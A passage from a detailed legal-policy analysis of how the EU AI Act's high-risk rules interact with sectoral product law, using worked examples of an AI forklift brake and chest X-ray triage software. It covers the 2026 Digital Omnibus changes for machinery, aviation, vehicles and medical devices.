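Some critics add that a company could face two authorities, and two fines, for the same fault. This is less likely for regulated products than for other AI, because the authority that supervises a Section A product normally also enforces the AI Act for it under Article 74(3).

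### The Bertelsmann Stiftung study

Much of this argument rests on companies' own accounts. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) collected such accounts systematically for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting between 38 and 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants in October. To cover a range of backgrounds, they chose participants from small and large companies in banking, healthcare, manufacturing, cars, technology and legal services, and from civil society organisations. Two researchers then coded the transcripts, grouping similar statements into themes without fixing the themes beforehand.

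This method can identify the kinds of problem that exist and how companies describe them, but not how common each problem is, because the participants were few and were chosen for variety rather than at random. The interviews also took place almost three years before the high-risk rules would apply to regulated products, so participants could describe their expectations and preparations but not what an assessment under those rules had actually cost.

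Most participants supported the Act's aims. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, and civil society groups that had once criticised the Act now defended it. The companies complained about overlap with other rules. N26, a German online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped "more or less 90%" with German risk management rules for banks. That figure has little bearing on the dispute about products, because banking does not appear in Section A and a bank's credit scoring is high-risk under Annex III.

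The remarks on medical devices are more relevant. The head of compliance at Tiplu, which makes software for hospitals, wanted to keep one assessment with the company's existing notified body, which would add the AI requirements to its checklist. Article 43(3) already provides for something close to this. But the arrangement works only if the notified body qualifies under the AI Act, and in autumn 2025 Tiplu did not know who would audit it or how. The company's problem was thus largely late implementation, which a move to Section B would not in itself fix.

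The chief executive of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, warned that a separate AI review may have to wait if the body that approved the device is fully booked, even though each review may need information from the other. She wanted a guarantee that the two sets of requirements would be combined.

By contrast, BMW's contribution shows that Section B can also create uncertainty. Cars are already in Section B, where the industry wanted all products to be, yet BMW was unsure whether, when and how the AI requirements would be added to vehicle approval law. It wondered whether the EU would adapt them carefully or just copy and paste them. It also pointed out that the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which has since been narrowed, might cover more parts than vehicle approval law does.

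Hacker and colleagues nevertheless recommended moving all the Section A laws to Section B, with a safeguard. Each sector law would have to incorporate AI requirements by 2 August 2028, and any that missed the date would automatically return to Section A. The safeguard would address the fear that products might escape AI rules indefinitely. But manufacturers in a sector that was running late would not know until the deadline which law to prepare for, and some would probably prepare for both.

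The recommendation goes well beyond the interviews, and the researchers acknowledge that their proposals also draw on their own professional judgement. They expected the updates to deal mainly with human oversight, the only element that Tiplu considered really new. That seems too narrow, because some sector laws may also fail to cover unrepresentative training data or deliberate attacks on a model. Each law has to be checked separately, and a handful of interviews in healthcare and engineering cannot establish what the laws on toys or gas appliances cover.

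The same study also proposed extending the sectoral approach beyond product law. It would have removed recruitment and other employment uses from Annex III and regulated them through a separate directive on AI at work, on which employers and unions would have to be consulted. Credit scoring and insurance would have gone back to financial law. The 2026 amendment adopted neither proposal.

### The estimate of €600,000 per firm

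In a May 2026 statement, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE estimated that the deal on machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. Its April document had given almost the same figure for the initial cost of complying. That document estimated that a company with 50 employees that builds an AI safety component into its product would pay nearly €600,000 initially, plus €150,000 in each later year.

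The association insisted throughout the campaign that a move to Section B would change only the procedure and leave every high-risk obligation in place. If so, a machine maker will still have to test its AI, document it and check its training data. It can save only the cost of duplicated work, not the total cost of meeting these obligations, and neither document gives an estimate of that saving.

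The source of the figure is also unclear. In April the association said it had used the Commission's methodology, notably from the study behind the 2021 impact assessment. In May it cited a March 2025 report for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Robert Kilian co-wrote both that report and the Bertelsmann study, so they are not independent evidence.

The Commission's 2021 estimate, including testing and a notified body's review, was about €29,000 per system, roughly a twentieth of DIGITALEUROPE's €600,000. It left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, but DIGITALEUROPE itself argues that device makers already have one. Expensive legal advice or several AI systems per firm might explain the gap, but neither of the association's documents breaks down the €600,000.

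The estimate also does not seem to describe a typical firm. DIGITALEUROPE put the total burden at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers, an average of about €14,000 each. If an affected firm paid €600,000 in the first year and €150,000 in each of the next four, €31 billion would cover about 26,000 firms, or roughly one manufacturer in 85. On the association's own numbers, the high figure can apply only to a small minority. For a 50-employee company in that minority, even half the amount would be a serious expense, but the estimate does not show how much a move to Section B would save.

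### The case for keeping products under the AI Act

In recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union responds to the charge that the AI Act duplicates product laws. The Act deals with risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. According to the recital, it therefore complements the product laws "without duplicating them". For example, EU law on gas appliances covers dangers such as leaks and poor combustion, but it was not written to check whether a self-learning boiler control behaves predictably in a house unlike those in its training data.

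Recital 37 also lists the provisions that let companies merge their paperwork: Article 8(2) for testing and documentation, Article 9(10) for risk management and Article 17(3) for quality management. Companies still have to meet every requirement in both laws. The recital's claim that nothing is duplicated is hard to reconcile with the decision to create a procedure for overlaps, or with recital 42 of the same regulation, which states that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap.

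A broad group of organisations outside the EU institutions opposed the move to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE summarises their objections in order to answer them. TÜV AI.Lab, part of the testing and certification industry, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A had no requirements specific to AI. It argued that moving these laws would in practice exempt the products they cover from such requirements. The German Trade Union Confederation warned that people who work alongside machines would lose protection. In April, 32 organisations, including the European consumer association BEUC and bodies representing doctors and hospitals, signed an open letter against the plan.

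DIGITALEUROPE replied that TÜV AI.Lab had described the laws as they stood, and that the Commission would add the missing requirements. This fairly describes Parliament's plan, but protection would then have depended on the Commission completing twelve sets of rules on time. The certification industry predicted a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE expected any extra delay to be negligible, because the Commission could use secondary legislation instead of a full legislative procedure for each law.

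Financial interests probably influenced both estimates. Certification companies earn money from outside assessments, and DIGITALEUROPE's members pay for them. The record of existing Section B laws gives some support to the pessimists. In recital 27 of the 2026 regulation, the EU still expected those laws to incorporate the AI requirements only "in due course". A strict deadline would reduce the risk, and legislators evidently thought so when they set one for machinery. Even with a deadline, the Commission would have had to draft twelve sets of rules in about two years, and the standards bodies would have needed more time to work out the technical details.

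Defenders of Section A also feared that the rules would diverge. Each of the twelve product laws could end up with its own version of the requirement on training data, revised at a different time. A supplier that sells one module to several sectors would have to follow all the changes. Notified bodies would have to build up AI expertise sector by sector, and a bias-testing method that worked in one sector might not be accepted in another.

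DIGITALEUROPE pointed to a safeguard in Parliament's text, under which the sector rules "shall not go beyond the requirements laid down in" the AI Act. This limit would have protected manufacturers against stricter rules in one sector, but on its own it would not have stopped the Commission from writing weaker ones. The final regulation is more balanced on machinery, where it calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

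The association's other reply on consistency is more convincing. Even under Section A, national authorities in each sector supervise the products, and the AI Office has no general power over them. Lift inspectors in Portugal and medical device inspectors in Poland could therefore interpret the same article of the AI Act differently. A shared text limits such differences, because standards bodies and courts can work from the same wording, but it does not prevent them.

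### How Article 2(13) reduces overlaps

Article 2(13) of the AI Act sets out the compromise for the eleven remaining laws. Products covered by these laws stay in Section A, but the Commission can reduce individual AI Act requirements where a sector law already serves the same purpose. DIGITALEUROPE had criticised the lack of such a mechanism.

The article applies to AI that is high-risk through the product route in Article 6(1). The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, which set the core requirements, from risk management to accuracy and security. It may also limit Articles 17 to 25, which cover company duties such as quality management, record-keeping and correcting faulty systems, as well as the duties of importers and distributors.

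The Commission cannot use Article 2(13) to limit monitoring after sale under Article 72 or the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73. The provision therefore does not address SAP's complaint in the Bertelsmann interviews that companies might have to report the same incident under several laws.

The Commission may limit an AI Act requirement only "where and to the extent that" the sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that requirement does. The limitation must also not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

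Medical device law, for example, already requires a company that makes diagnostic software to have quality management procedures for controlling design changes and handling complaints. If the Commission finds these requirements equivalent to those in Article 17 of the AI Act, it can release the company from the matching parts of that article. Article 17 also requires procedures for managing data, including its collection and labelling. If medical device law has nothing as strict, that part continues to apply.

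Article 10, on data quality, will be harder to limit. A sector law might ensure that a device is safe for the average user without requiring training data that represent people of different ages or skin colours. Such a law may protect safety well but fundamental rights badly. The safeguard on overall protection makes it difficult to argue that equivalence on safety alone is enough, although the wording of the equivalence test, "health, safety or fundamental rights", might allow that reading.

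The Commission must make these decisions in delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Each act must specify the AI systems concerned, the requirements that may be limited, and the conditions and extent of the limitation. The Council of the EU's press release refers to implementing acts instead, but the text in the Official Journal is authoritative. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting to it, whereas implementing acts are overseen by a committee of member state representatives and Parliament has no veto.

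The press release also describes the mechanism more narrowly than Article 2(13) does, as a solution for sector laws with "similar AI-specific requirements". Under that test, the mechanism would apply to almost nothing, because TÜV AI.Lab found such requirements in only one of the twelve laws. That law was presumably machinery law, which already has rules on autonomous machines and has now left Section A. Under Article 2(13), a general duty to manage risks could pass the equivalence test without referring to AI, if it protects people as well as Article 9 does.

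The relief manufacturers get will therefore depend on how strictly the Commission compares the laws. A strict comparison would leave most requirements in place, since few product laws deal with bias or attacks on a model. A looser comparison would save companies more work, but opponents could argue in court that the Commission had exceeded its powers by lowering protection.

The timetable is tight for companies as well. If the Commission meets its deadline, manufacturers will have a year to adjust before the high-risk rules apply to their products on 2 August 2028. If it is late, they will presumably have to prepare for the full requirements. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification, and Denmark complained about this in its comments to the Council of the EU.

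The European Union added some smaller forms of relief. An AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting those of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Commission is to ask the standards bodies for documents that combine AI standards with sector standards, so that a company can work from one text. By 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts, it must also publish guidelines on how to use Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) to reduce the burden. The draft guidelines it released in May 2026 cover classification, so a manufacturer can use them to judge whether its product is high-risk, but not to find out which requirements the Commission will limit.

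## Machinery: AI rules moved into sector law

Machinery is the only sector the EU has moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so that the sector's own product law will set the requirements for high-risk AI. That law, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots, forklifts, circular saws and much other equipment with powered moving parts, as well as safety components sold separately, including software. It contained some rules on machine learning before the move, and the Commission must add more by 2 August 2028.

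### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The European Union wrote these rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, the maker must assess the hazards that could arise as its behaviour evolves in the way the maker intends. For example, a robot that learns to stack boxes faster may start to move its arm along paths it never used when new.

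Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Several apply specifically to self-evolving machines:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people and tell operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why.
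- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year.

Other requirements apply to every machine. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders, and a machine must not change its own settings in a way that creates danger, even while it is learning. It must also protect safety-critical software against tampering and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

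These rules overlap with the AI Act's articles on risk management, logs, human oversight and security. Unlike Article 10 of the Act, they do not require training data to represent the people a machine will encounter.

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation determines who assesses a machine. A notified body must always assess products in the six Part A categories. Two of these categories concern machine learning: self-evolving safety components sold separately, and machines with self-evolving safety systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system. Part B has 19 categories, including chainsaws and "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For machines in neither part, the manufacturer always does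 the assessment.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that continue to learn in use, or also the far more common systems whose makers freeze the trained model before sale. IBF Solutions, a company that specialises in machinery safety rules, reports that industry representatives consider the question unsettled and find it hard to choose a software design as a result. The ordinary meaning favours the narrow reading, since a frozen model does not evolve, but under that reading many neural networks that protect workers would not need outside assessment.

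### What the Commission must add

As with other Section B products, only Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The sandbox rules in Articles 57 to 59 will also apply once machinery law incorporates the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

The Digital Omnibus on AI requires the Commission to add requirements for AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. The additions must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains the core requirements in Articles 9 to 15. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents, and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

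The word "reflect" gives the Commission some freedom. The UK government has examined the change because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from its Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, suggests that the Commission may adapt the requirements to the sector and leave out those that machinery law already covers. For instance, the Commission could keep the existing one-year record of safety decisions instead of adding a second rule on logs.

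Some of the requirements fit Annex III poorly. The annex lists properties that a machine must have, whereas quality management and incident reporting are duties of a company. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, while machinery law deals mainly with health and safety. A detector that often misses wheelchair users is a safety problem, so a rule on training data could address it. It is less clear how the Commission would deal with discrimination that puts nobody in physical danger.

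Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act are relevant but missing from the list. Article 25 requires the supplier of an AI component and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information the supplier will give. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Neither article applies directly to machinery any longer. The Commission could hardly reproduce the employer's duty in Annex III, because that annex concerns the design and construction of machines.

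The timetable is also tight. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the 2 August 2028 deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April. If it waited that long, manufacturers would have only about four months to prepare for the final requirements.

### A forklift before and after the move

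*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI detects an imminent collision and triggers the emergency brake. Ståhl and Romani work for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed moving the AI rules for machinery into sector law. Forklifts are not listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers normally assess their own forklifts.

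If the braking system keeps learning from the warehouse where it is used, it falls under Part A. A notified body must then assess the system, but does not have to assess the rest of the truck. The system is also high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because it is a safety component and machinery law requires an outside assessment. The table compares its treatment under the two sections, and both columns include the 2026 postponement.

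| | If machinery had stayed in Section A | Now, in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Machinery notified body that also meets the AI Act's conditions | Machinery notified body |
| Requirements | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation, including the AI requirements the Commission adds |
| Standards | Machinery standards and AI Act standards | Machinery standards, with AI Act standards as a temporary substitute for AI |
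| Start of the high-risk AI requirements | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |

Article 43(3) of the AI Act would have combined the AI and machinery conformity assessments. The French occupational risk body EUROGIP therefore overstates the benefit of the move in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) when it describes it as one assessment instead of two. The maker still gains by having only one set of requirements to follow. It may also find an assessor more easily, because a machinery notified body no longer needs designation under the AI Act.

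If the maker freezes the model before sale, and "self-evolving" covers only systems that continue to learn, the result depends on who sells the detector. If a supplier sells it as a separate device, it falls under Part B, and the supplier may be able to assess it without a notified body. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the device is still high-risk, because the option of self-assessment does not change its classification.

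A forklift maker might instead develop the same detector and build it into its own trucks. Machinery law counts a device as a safety component only if it is sold separately, so the built-in detector does not appear to fall under Part B. The truck is in neither part. On a literal reading, the maker would assess everything itself and the AI would not be high-risk. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also concludes that products outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1). Workers face the same danger if either detector fails. The move to Section B did not cause this difference, since Article 6(1) applies under both sections.

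The maker must also find suitable standards. Under a new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to conform to the AI requirements in Annex III until equivalent standards or specifications exist under machinery law. The provision offers little help for now because most of the AI Act's standards are still missing.

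It may also not make self-assessment available for Part B products. A maker can self-assess only if it follows standards "specific to that category of machinery" or related product. A general AI standard on data quality is hardly specific to people detectors. The maker might therefore have a presumption of conformity on the AI requirements and still need a notified body.

Machinery standards are not ready for AI either. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission planned to cite them again under the new regulation, with restrictions where they did not cover new requirements such as those on AI safety. Some participants were concerned that the standards only partly covered AI and protection against tampering. The Commission's guide to applying the regulation,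 which has a section on AI, was also unfinished and will not be binding.

Certificates already issued for machines under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire. For the new requirements, the European Commission expects supplementary certificates covering only AI safety, protection against tampering, or both. Where no harmonised standard exists, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise makers to base their risk assessment on current technical standards and to consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

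### The amended definition of a safety component

The AI Act's definition of a safety component has two alternatives. In July 2026, the European Union narrowed the first, which now depends on the safety purpose the provider intends. It did not change the second, which covers systems whose failure would endanger people or property.

Recital 7 of the amending law lists purposes that do not count as safety functions: user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience, and quality control unrelated to safety. The exclusion applies only to systems intended solely for these purposes. Being part of a regulated product does not in itself give a system a safety function.

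The amendment changed less than it may seem to, because the European Commission had already interpreted the old definition in nearly the same way in its draft guidelines. The guidelines also describe the evidence for each alternative. A product's instructions, technical documentation and advertising show its intended purpose, so the provider has considerable control over the first alternative. It has much less control over the second, which depends on how the system is built and what happens when it fails. Failures include missed detections, late responses and a gradual loss of accuracy. The danger must be real in the particular product, and financial loss or inconvenience is not enough.

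Suppose the forklift has a second AI function, meant to save battery power by suggesting the order in which the driver should collect pallets. The braking function is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injuries, but the pallet planner is not, because it is meant to improve efficiency and a bad suggestion only wastes time. The two functions have different classifications even if they run on the same computer.

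If the planner also steers the truck, its purpose is still efficiency, but an error could make the truck hit someone. That makes the planner a safety component under the second alternative. The draft guidelines give a similar example of a crop sprayer whose AI saves chemicals but could spray people nearby.

The steering function would probably still not be high-risk. Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I covers self-learning systems only if they ensure safety functions, which the regulation defines as protective measures against a risk. Steering is not a protective measure, and forklifts are not listed for any other reason, so the steering function does not meet the second condition in Article 6(1), which requires an outside assessment under sector law. It could therefore face less strict checks than AI that protects workers from the truck. General machinery requirements would still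 apply to the steering, including the rule that errors in a control system must not create hazards.

### The trade unions' objections

Ståhl and Romani argue that the move leaves workers in a "two-year limbo" until the Commission adds AI requirements to machinery law. The amended dates weaken this argument, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules for all Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the rules would not have applied to it before then. Workers therefore lose a year of protection because of the postponement, not the move.

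Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have taken effect automatically. After the move, they depend on a delegated act. A gap will open if the Commission misses the deadline, because the law provides no fallback. Hacker, Kilian and Costas had proposed an automatic return to Section A, but the legislators did not adopt it.

The unions also object that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. They are right about training data, bias and quality management, but they overlook the Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving machines. In their forklift scenario, there is no record of why the system failed to recognise a worker. From January 2027, the Regulation will require self-evolving safety systems to record data on such decisions.

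However, the record exists "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Machinery Regulation does not give drivers or safety representatives a right to see it. If the maker froze the model before sale, the duty to keep the record might not apply. The unions' complaint about accountability is therefore still largely valid, although the regulation already requires more than they acknowledge.

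Ståhl and Romani accept that the AI Act's standards could provide some continuity until 2028, but argue that standards cannot replace law. They are right, because a standard on training data can give a presumption of conformity only if there is a corresponding legal requirement, and machinery law does not have one yet. Until the delegated act applies, a maker can follow the standard voluntarily, but authorities have no such requirement to enforce.

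Their remaining concern is that narrowing the definition of a safety component further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition includes such braking if the maker intends it to prevent injuries. Recital 7 excludes user assistance, so a maker might call the system driver assistance, but it could still qualify as a safety component because its failure would be dangerous. The draft guidelines apply this reasoning to lane assistance in cars.

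The worry about future changes has some basis. AI-supported braking might well not have counted as a safety function under the narrower test that Parliament proposed in March 2026, because a forklift with a driver and ordinary brakes could probably meet EU safety requirements without it.

Manufacturers reply that the move changes the procedure but keeps the obligations, as DIGITALEUROPE insisted throughout its campaign. The legislators set the 2028 deadline to avoid a legal gap. EUROGIP agrees that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on the delegated acts. The unions answer that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline and publish a timetable showing how it will transfer each safeguard. This would also help manufacturers, who are already designing machines they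 will sell after 2028.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade concluded that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk test, though it expects the number to grow. It based this conclusion on its impression from meetings with companies and other stakeholders, not on a count. If the conclusion is right, the move currently removes few machines from the AI Act's requirements and saves the machinery industry as a whole less than its campaign suggested.

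### Aviation and motor vehicles

Civil aviation and motor vehicles have been in Section B since the AI Act's adoption in 2024. For these sectors, the Commission need only take the Act's core requirements into account and has no deadline, which is a weaker duty than it has for machinery.

The AI Act has so far changed these sector laws mainly by adding instructions to the Commission. In July 2026, the European Union still expected the AI requirements to follow later. Progress has been slow partly because the amendments containing the instructions have applied only since 27 July 2026.

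The EU also had to correct the AI Act's amendments to aviation law. These require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, but the original Act had not added this duty to all the relevant articles. The Digital Omnibus on AI added it to seven more. It left the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures in place, so new aircraft remain subject to aviation's own safety checks while specific AI requirements are pending.

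When a lorry has a loading crane, vehicle law covers the lorry and machinery law covers the crane. If the crane has a high-risk AI system that stops it when someone walks under the load, that system must by 2 August 2028 meet requirements that reflect the AI Act. The EU has set no such deadline for AI that brakes the lorry when someone steps into the road.

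## Medical devices: two laws for one product

Medical devices are still in Section A of Annex I, so from 2 August 2028 the maker of a device with high-risk AI must follow both device law and the AI Act. Device law consists of the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, and a parallel regulation (IVDR) on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving both regulations to Section B. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the proposal a year later.

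Suppose a company sells hospitals software that checks every chest X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung. The software moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's reading list, but the radiologist still reads every image. If the software misses a case, a patient who needs immediate treatment waits in the normal queue. If it raises too many false alarms, other urgent patients wait longer and the staff may start to ignore it.

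### How the software becomes high-risk

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The MDR has four risk classes, from I (low) through IIa and IIb to III (high), and Rule 11 of its Annex VIII covers software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage.

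The maker of the X-ray software would probably argue for Class IIb, since a delay could seriously harm a patient but a radiologist eventually reads the image. A stricter reading would put it in Class III, because a collapsed lung can be fatal. The class affects how closely a notified body examines the product, but the software is high-risk under the AI Act in either class.

MDCG 2025-6, guidance from June 2025, explains why. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the national device authorities work together, issued it jointly with the AI Board, the equivalent group for the AI Act. Under the guidance, AI that is itself a medical device meets the first condition of Article 6(1), whether or not it is also a safety component (MDCG, 2025). The X-ray software meets the second condition because every device in Classes IIa, IIb and III needs assessment by a notified body. Most Class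 I devices do not, so AI in them is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

A product's device class determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not raise its device class. Any change to Rule 11 therefore also changes how much medical software counts as high-risk under the Act.

Under certain conditions, device law lets a hospital make devices for its own patients without involving a notified body, and the MDCG concludes that AI in such devices is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Articles 9 to 15 might therefore not apply to an X-ray tool that a hospital develops itself, although missing a collapsed lung is just as dangerous with that tool as with a commercial one.

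Annex III of the AI Act may cover some of these tools, because its high-risk uses include emergency healthcare patient triage. Software that decides whose image a radiologist reads first in an emergency department could count as a triage system, whatever its device class. Software that orders a routine reading list fits the wording less well.

### What the maker must do

The company first states which patients and findings the software is for, which X-ray machines it works with and who acts on a flag. Both laws require the software's data and performance to be assessed against this intended purpose. If the company limits the software to adults, it needs no images of children, but it cannot sell the software for use on a children's ward.

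The AI Act requires a quality management system with at least thirteen elements. Device makers already have several of these, such as written procedures for testing, and the MDCG encourages them to add the missing ones to their existing system. Device law requires the single technical file to describe the software's architecture and how the software processes data. For the AI Act, the maker adds information on matters such as data governance and the computing resources used for training.

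The company then trains the software, tests it and evaluates it clinically. A notified body examines the file and audits the quality management system before the software goes on sale. Afterwards the company must keep collecting data on how the software performs in hospitals.

### The requirements compared

The table sets out the main duties as they will apply to the X-ray software from August 2028 if device law stays in Section A.

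| | Both laws | Only the AI Act | Only device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process over the product's whole life | Risks to fundamental rights | An explicit test of risk against clinical benefit |
| Clinical evidence | Tests of performance for the intended purpose | Accuracy figures in the instructions | A clinical evaluation, updated after sale |
| Data quality and bias | Data that represent the intended patients | Detailed rules on training data, including checks for bias | Rules on the conduct of clinical studies |
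| Human oversight | Clear instructions and a design that limits errors in use | Means to override and stop the system, and oversight duties for the hospital | No separate duty of oversight |
| Logging | Records for monitoring after sale | Automatic logs of events | A unique identifier for tracing the device |
| Changes after sale | Renewed checks after important changes | An exemption for changes the first assessment covered | Notified body approval of changes that affect safety or performance |
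| Incident reports | A duty to report, for different kinds of incident | Breaches of fundamental rights law | Deaths and serious harm to health |

Device law has stricter requirements for clinical evidence than the AI Act. If the software found nearly all the collapsed lungs in a set of stored images, it would largely meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement. Under device law, the maker must also show that the software benefits patients, for example by helping radiologists reach urgent cases sooner without leaving other patients waiting too long.

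Device law concentrates on evidence about the finished product, which must come from well-designed studies, while Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to train the software. Training data matters because a model can learn the wrong thing from it. For example, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in hospital images might learn to recognise the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. It would then do well on images of treated patients and miss the untreated ones. A good clinical study could reveal this fault before sale, but a maker that examines its training images can correct it earlier and more cheaply.

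The MDCG wants the data to reflect patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, as well as the setting where staff will use the device. For the X-ray software, the setting would include the portable machines that hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The AI Act also lets a maker process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias.

The word "validation" can also cause confusion. Under the AI Act, validation data are used to evaluate and tune a model during development, while testing data are used for an independent check before sale. Device engineers normally use "validation" to mean checking that a finished product meets its users' needs. A company with a single technical file has to make clear which meaning it intends each time it uses the word.

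The AI Act adds most to device law on human oversight, because it places duties on hospitals as well as makers. The radiologist must be able to disregard the software's ranking, and the hospital must assign competent people to oversee the system. The hospital must also monitor the system's operation and check any input data it controls. The MDCG warns that the AI Act's "deployer" is not the same as device law's "user", the professional or lay person who operates a device. In this case, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user. Device law has no equivalent set of duties for the hospital as an organisation.

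The requirement for automatic logs is also largely new. A useful log for the X-ray software would record the time, the software version and the score for each image. If the software began to miss more cases after the hospital bought a new X-ray machine, the maker could use the log to find when performance fell. According to the MDCG, logging should also help makers detect bias that their pre-sale checks missed.

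The AI Act makes planned updates somewhat easier. If the maker describes in its technical file how it will retrain the software, and the notified body assesses the plan, retraining within the plan is not a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment under the AI Act. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* that the joint guidance also covers such predetermined changes. But the maker may still need the notified body's approval under device law.

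The two laws overlap least on incident reports. The maker must report a death or serious harm to the device authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. Article 73(10) of the AI Act exempts device makers from reporting the same harm again and requires them to report only breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An ordinary missed case would need only the device report, but the company might have to file both if the software systematically put patients from one ethnic group lower on the list and one of them died.

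The joint guidance treats the two laws as complementary, since device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The comparison largely supports this view, and the AI Act adds the most on training data, logs and the hospital's duties. Yet the guidance gives makers limited practical help. It is not binding, and it mostly lists what the documents must cover without specifying how much evidence is enough. It also postpones explaining how the data requirements apply to medical devices until the Commission has issued general guidelines for all sectors.

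### The shortage of notified bodies

Whether makers can manage two laws at once depends partly on the notified bodies. By December 2025 the member states had designated 51 under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The sector has more than 38,000 companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. Many make only Class I products and need no notified body, so the ratio of companies to notified bodies overstates the shortage.

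When the MDR took effect in May 2021, so few bodies were designated to certify devices that certification became a bottleneck. The EU has since given older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, to obtain certificates under the new rules. Some diagnostic tests have until the end of 2029. According to DIGITALEUROPE, certification takes one to two years, and the European Commission names unpredictable certification times as a weakness of the system.

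Many notified bodies will still be working through older devices when the AI Act's high-risk rules start in August 2028, and fewer than half intended to seek designation under the Act. If certifying the X-ray software takes 18 months, the company must apply by February 2027 to have the certificate in time. That is almost a year before the deadline for notified bodies to apply for designation.

Moving device law to Section B would remove the need for that designation, but notified bodies would still need more people who can assess a neural network to apply any AI requirements that the Commission later added to device law.

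### What the Commission proposed

The proposal of 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would broadly reform device law. The DSV (2026), which represents Germany's social insurers, counts changes to more than three quarters of the MDR's articles and warns that they could have far-reaching effects on patient safety. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that, among other changes, the reform would end the fixed five-year recertification cycle.

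Article 4 of the proposal moves the two device regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where they are points 11 and 12, to Section B, where they become points 21 and 22. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) calls this move central to the reforms for AI devices. The X-ray software would still be classified as high-risk, but its maker would no longer have to follow Articles 9 to 15 directly, and the hospital would no longer have a deployer's duties.

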